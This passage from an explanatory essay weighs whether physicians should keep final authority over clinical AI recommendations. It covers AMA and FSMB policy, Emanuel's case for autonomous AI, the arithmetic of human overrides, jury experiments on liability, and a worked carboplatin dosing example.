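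Under the policy, the physician should also apply her judgment earlier in the care plan as the potential for harm rises. For chemotherapy, she could check the patient's kidney function and set the target before anyone builds a plan around the AI's dose. But the policy is about when she interprets or acts on a recommendation, so it doesn't require her to form a view before seeing one.

The AMA's October framework for AI agents makes authority depend on evidence. As Kallur summarises it, a provider should ask what clinical function the AI performs, what evidence shows it can do so, what happens if it fails, what it may do and under what conditions, and who is responsible for the results. An AI that passed this test could be given a larger role. The older policy makes authority depend on a licence. The two are compatible as long as evidence determines how much an AI may do and a licence determines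 who supervises it. They will be harder to reconcile if an AI's record becomes better than its supervisor's.

The AMA has so far based its position on the physician's licence. In June, its delegates adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. An AMA article on its November policies is titled *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

Someone other than the physician sometimes makes the final judgment on an AI's output. Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente did so for deterioration alerts, and oncology pharmacists would under Zitu and colleagues' proposal. They decide what the output means, not how to treat the patient, so in principle their authority doesn't conflict with the physician's. In practice it can, because a nurse who judges an alert false may dismiss it before any physician hears of it. A hospital that gives nurses this power should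 check a sample of the alerts they dismiss.

A more radical position is that no clinician should have the last word. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They also argue that when an AI is consistently better than people, people who correct it make its results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows, and maybe many, by 2030.

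The reasoning behind this is sound up to a point. Suppose an AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, a figure Emanuel uses in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026). Out of 10,000 recommendations, 10 are wrong. A physician who corrects half of them prevents 5 errors. If she also wrongly changes one in 1,000 of the correct recommendations, she introduces about 10 errors and does more harm than good.

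The result depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In the invented hospital, where 40 drafts in 1,000 contain a harmful error, a physician who corrects half of the 40 does more good than harm as long as she introduces harmful errors into fewer than about 2 percent of the correct drafts. A team review should also make bad overrides rarer, because the pharmacist calculates the dose separately and would notice if the physician replaced a correct dose with a wrong one. The viewpoint's argument is therefore stronger against a physician who overrides the AI on her own than against a team that checks the draft together.

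AMA chief executive John Whyte replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, which he called an art. He also doubted that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. He may be right about what patients want, but that isn't evidence against the claim that AI alone would produce better results.

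According to Southwick, the cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the studies weren't based on real-world medicine and that the claim "remains unproven". In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji points out that doing better on a measurable step of care doesn't always help patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care in which AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't change how often treatment failed.

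*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) concedes more to the viewpoint, accepting that AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI on complex reasoning tasks. But it notes that such tests don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that few of the studies took place in real clinics. Two of the co-authors, Vinod and Neal Khosla, also have large financial interests in AI. They may still be right about 2030. But simulated cases are weak grounds for a hospital to let AI approve chemotherapy doses without a physician today, especially when the AI may be working from an outdated record.

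### Who is liable?

Courts generally ask whether a physician acted as a reasonable physician would have in similar circumstances. *Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, an article from the physicians' social network Sermo, quotes a commentator who says existing cases apply this standard whether or not the physician used AI.

If the oncologist had followed the draft and the patient had been harmed, saying that the AI chose the dose would probably have been a weak defense, because a reasonable oncologist checks current kidney function before ordering carboplatin. AMA policy holds that physicians should not be liable for a tool's performance when they neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety. This might cover a hidden fault in the algorithm, but it less clearly covers an outdated laboratory value that she could have noticed. The policy is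 also an association's position and doesn't bind courts.

Overriding the AI carries its own liability risk, which experiments have tested with members of the public standing in for jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and harm followed. When the AI recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice faced a lower risk of liability than those who rejected it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual care did not similarly lower the risk.

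In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50 percent sided with the patient, compared with 73 percent when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For lung cancer, the figures were 64 and 79 percent. In some comparisons, fewer participants sided with the patient if they were told how often the AI was wrong.

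Participants in both studies read short written stories and judged them alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Still, the results suggest that a physician worried about lawsuits has a reason to follow the AI's advice, at least when it looks conventional, as the carboplatin draft did.

The AMA wants to remove this incentive. On 9 November 2026 its House of Delegates adopted a policy to advocate for laws protecting physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Under the policy, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable, not the physician, when a defective AI product harms a patient.

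Such a law would make it easier to override a wrong draft. If worded too broadly, it could also protect a physician who dismissed a correct warning without reading it. A better version would protect an override only if the physician had recorded a clinical reason, which takes one sentence.

The AMA's policy protects physicians who reject an AI's recommendation, but not those who reject a pharmacist's. The experiments did not test that kind of disagreement either. Rejecting colleagues' advice is not negligent in itself, since experts often differ and someone has to choose. But if the oncologist had found a way to give 575 mg and the patient had died, the pharmacist's note with the current GFR would show that the oncologist knew of the danger. Jurors might well judge her more severely than if nobody had warned her, much as they did when an AI had found the bleed.

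Her colleagues could also be liable, even though the decision was hers. As the Louisiana nurse's case showed, a person who carries out an order despite unresolved doubts may be negligent. A hospital can also be liable if it lacks a working way for staff to escalate concerns. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a young man lost his leg after staff failed to act on signs that a plaster cast was cutting off his circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital, partly because the jury could find that nurses should have taken the problem to the hospital's authorities.

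### Does final authority make the physician the scapegoat?

The main objection to giving the physician final authority is that she may take the blame for faults in software she didn't design, buy or configure. Medical Protection warns that physicians may face claims whether they reject a sound output or follow a bad one. In a paper discussed in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026), it says they could become a "liability sink". The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a similar position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

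There are good grounds for this worry. Phillips explains that courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a "product" under the main product liability law, so a patient harmed by standalone AI may find it easier to sue the physician than the vendor. The law isn't entirely settled, and the Law Commission plans to review it. In the US, Law360 reports that Jesse Ehrenfeld objected on the AMA's behalf to principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which in his view make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools. The AMA favours shared liability.

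In focus groups with 18 US and EU surgeons, participants generally accepted that they remained ultimately responsible even when they used AI, according to Medical Economics (2025). Most doubted that manufacturers would bear much liability without a clear defect.

Physicians may be held responsible for everything that led up to a treatment choice, as the objection says, but giving them final authority over the choice doesn't require this. Someone has to choose the treatment, and the alternatives to a physician with final authority are worse. If the team voted, a nurse and a pharmacist could outvote an oncologist on which drug suits a tumour. If everyone had to agree, one mistaken person could block treatment indefinitely.

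The AMA's October liability framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. It also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that can make a customer pay for claims against the vendor. The AMA argues that protecting patients requires each party to be accountable for its own part, Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Under existing AMA policy, whoever mandates the use of an AI system should be liable when the mandate prevents others from reducing the risk.

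The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in keeping their authority while moving some of their liability to others. A vendor could fairly reply that those who insist on making the final decision should accept most of the consequences. The best answer is in the AMA's October framework for AI agents, which assigns accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A physician who knows more about the risks and can do more to prevent harm is therefore more accountable.

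These proposals are not yet law. NewsBreak's *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) reports that on 12 November the two bodies released the proceedings of a joint forum, which set out priorities for modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. Their cooperation is encouraging after their earlier disagreement on the question, but the proceedings don't change what a court will decide. The law is no clearer in most of Europe. Becker's Hospital Review cites a World Health Organization survey in which fewer than one in ten countries in the region had liability standards for AI errors.

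In the carboplatin case, the vendor knew best how the tool selected laboratory values and could have added a warning for when a newer result existed. The hospital connected the tool to its records and decided how much time the oncologist had for each draft. If she had signed 575 mg on the first morning without anyone mentioning the newer GFR, the vendor, the hospital and the oncologist would have shared responsibility for the error. Once the pharmacist had shown her the newer GFR of 45, the oncologist would have been mostly responsible for insisting on 575 mg.
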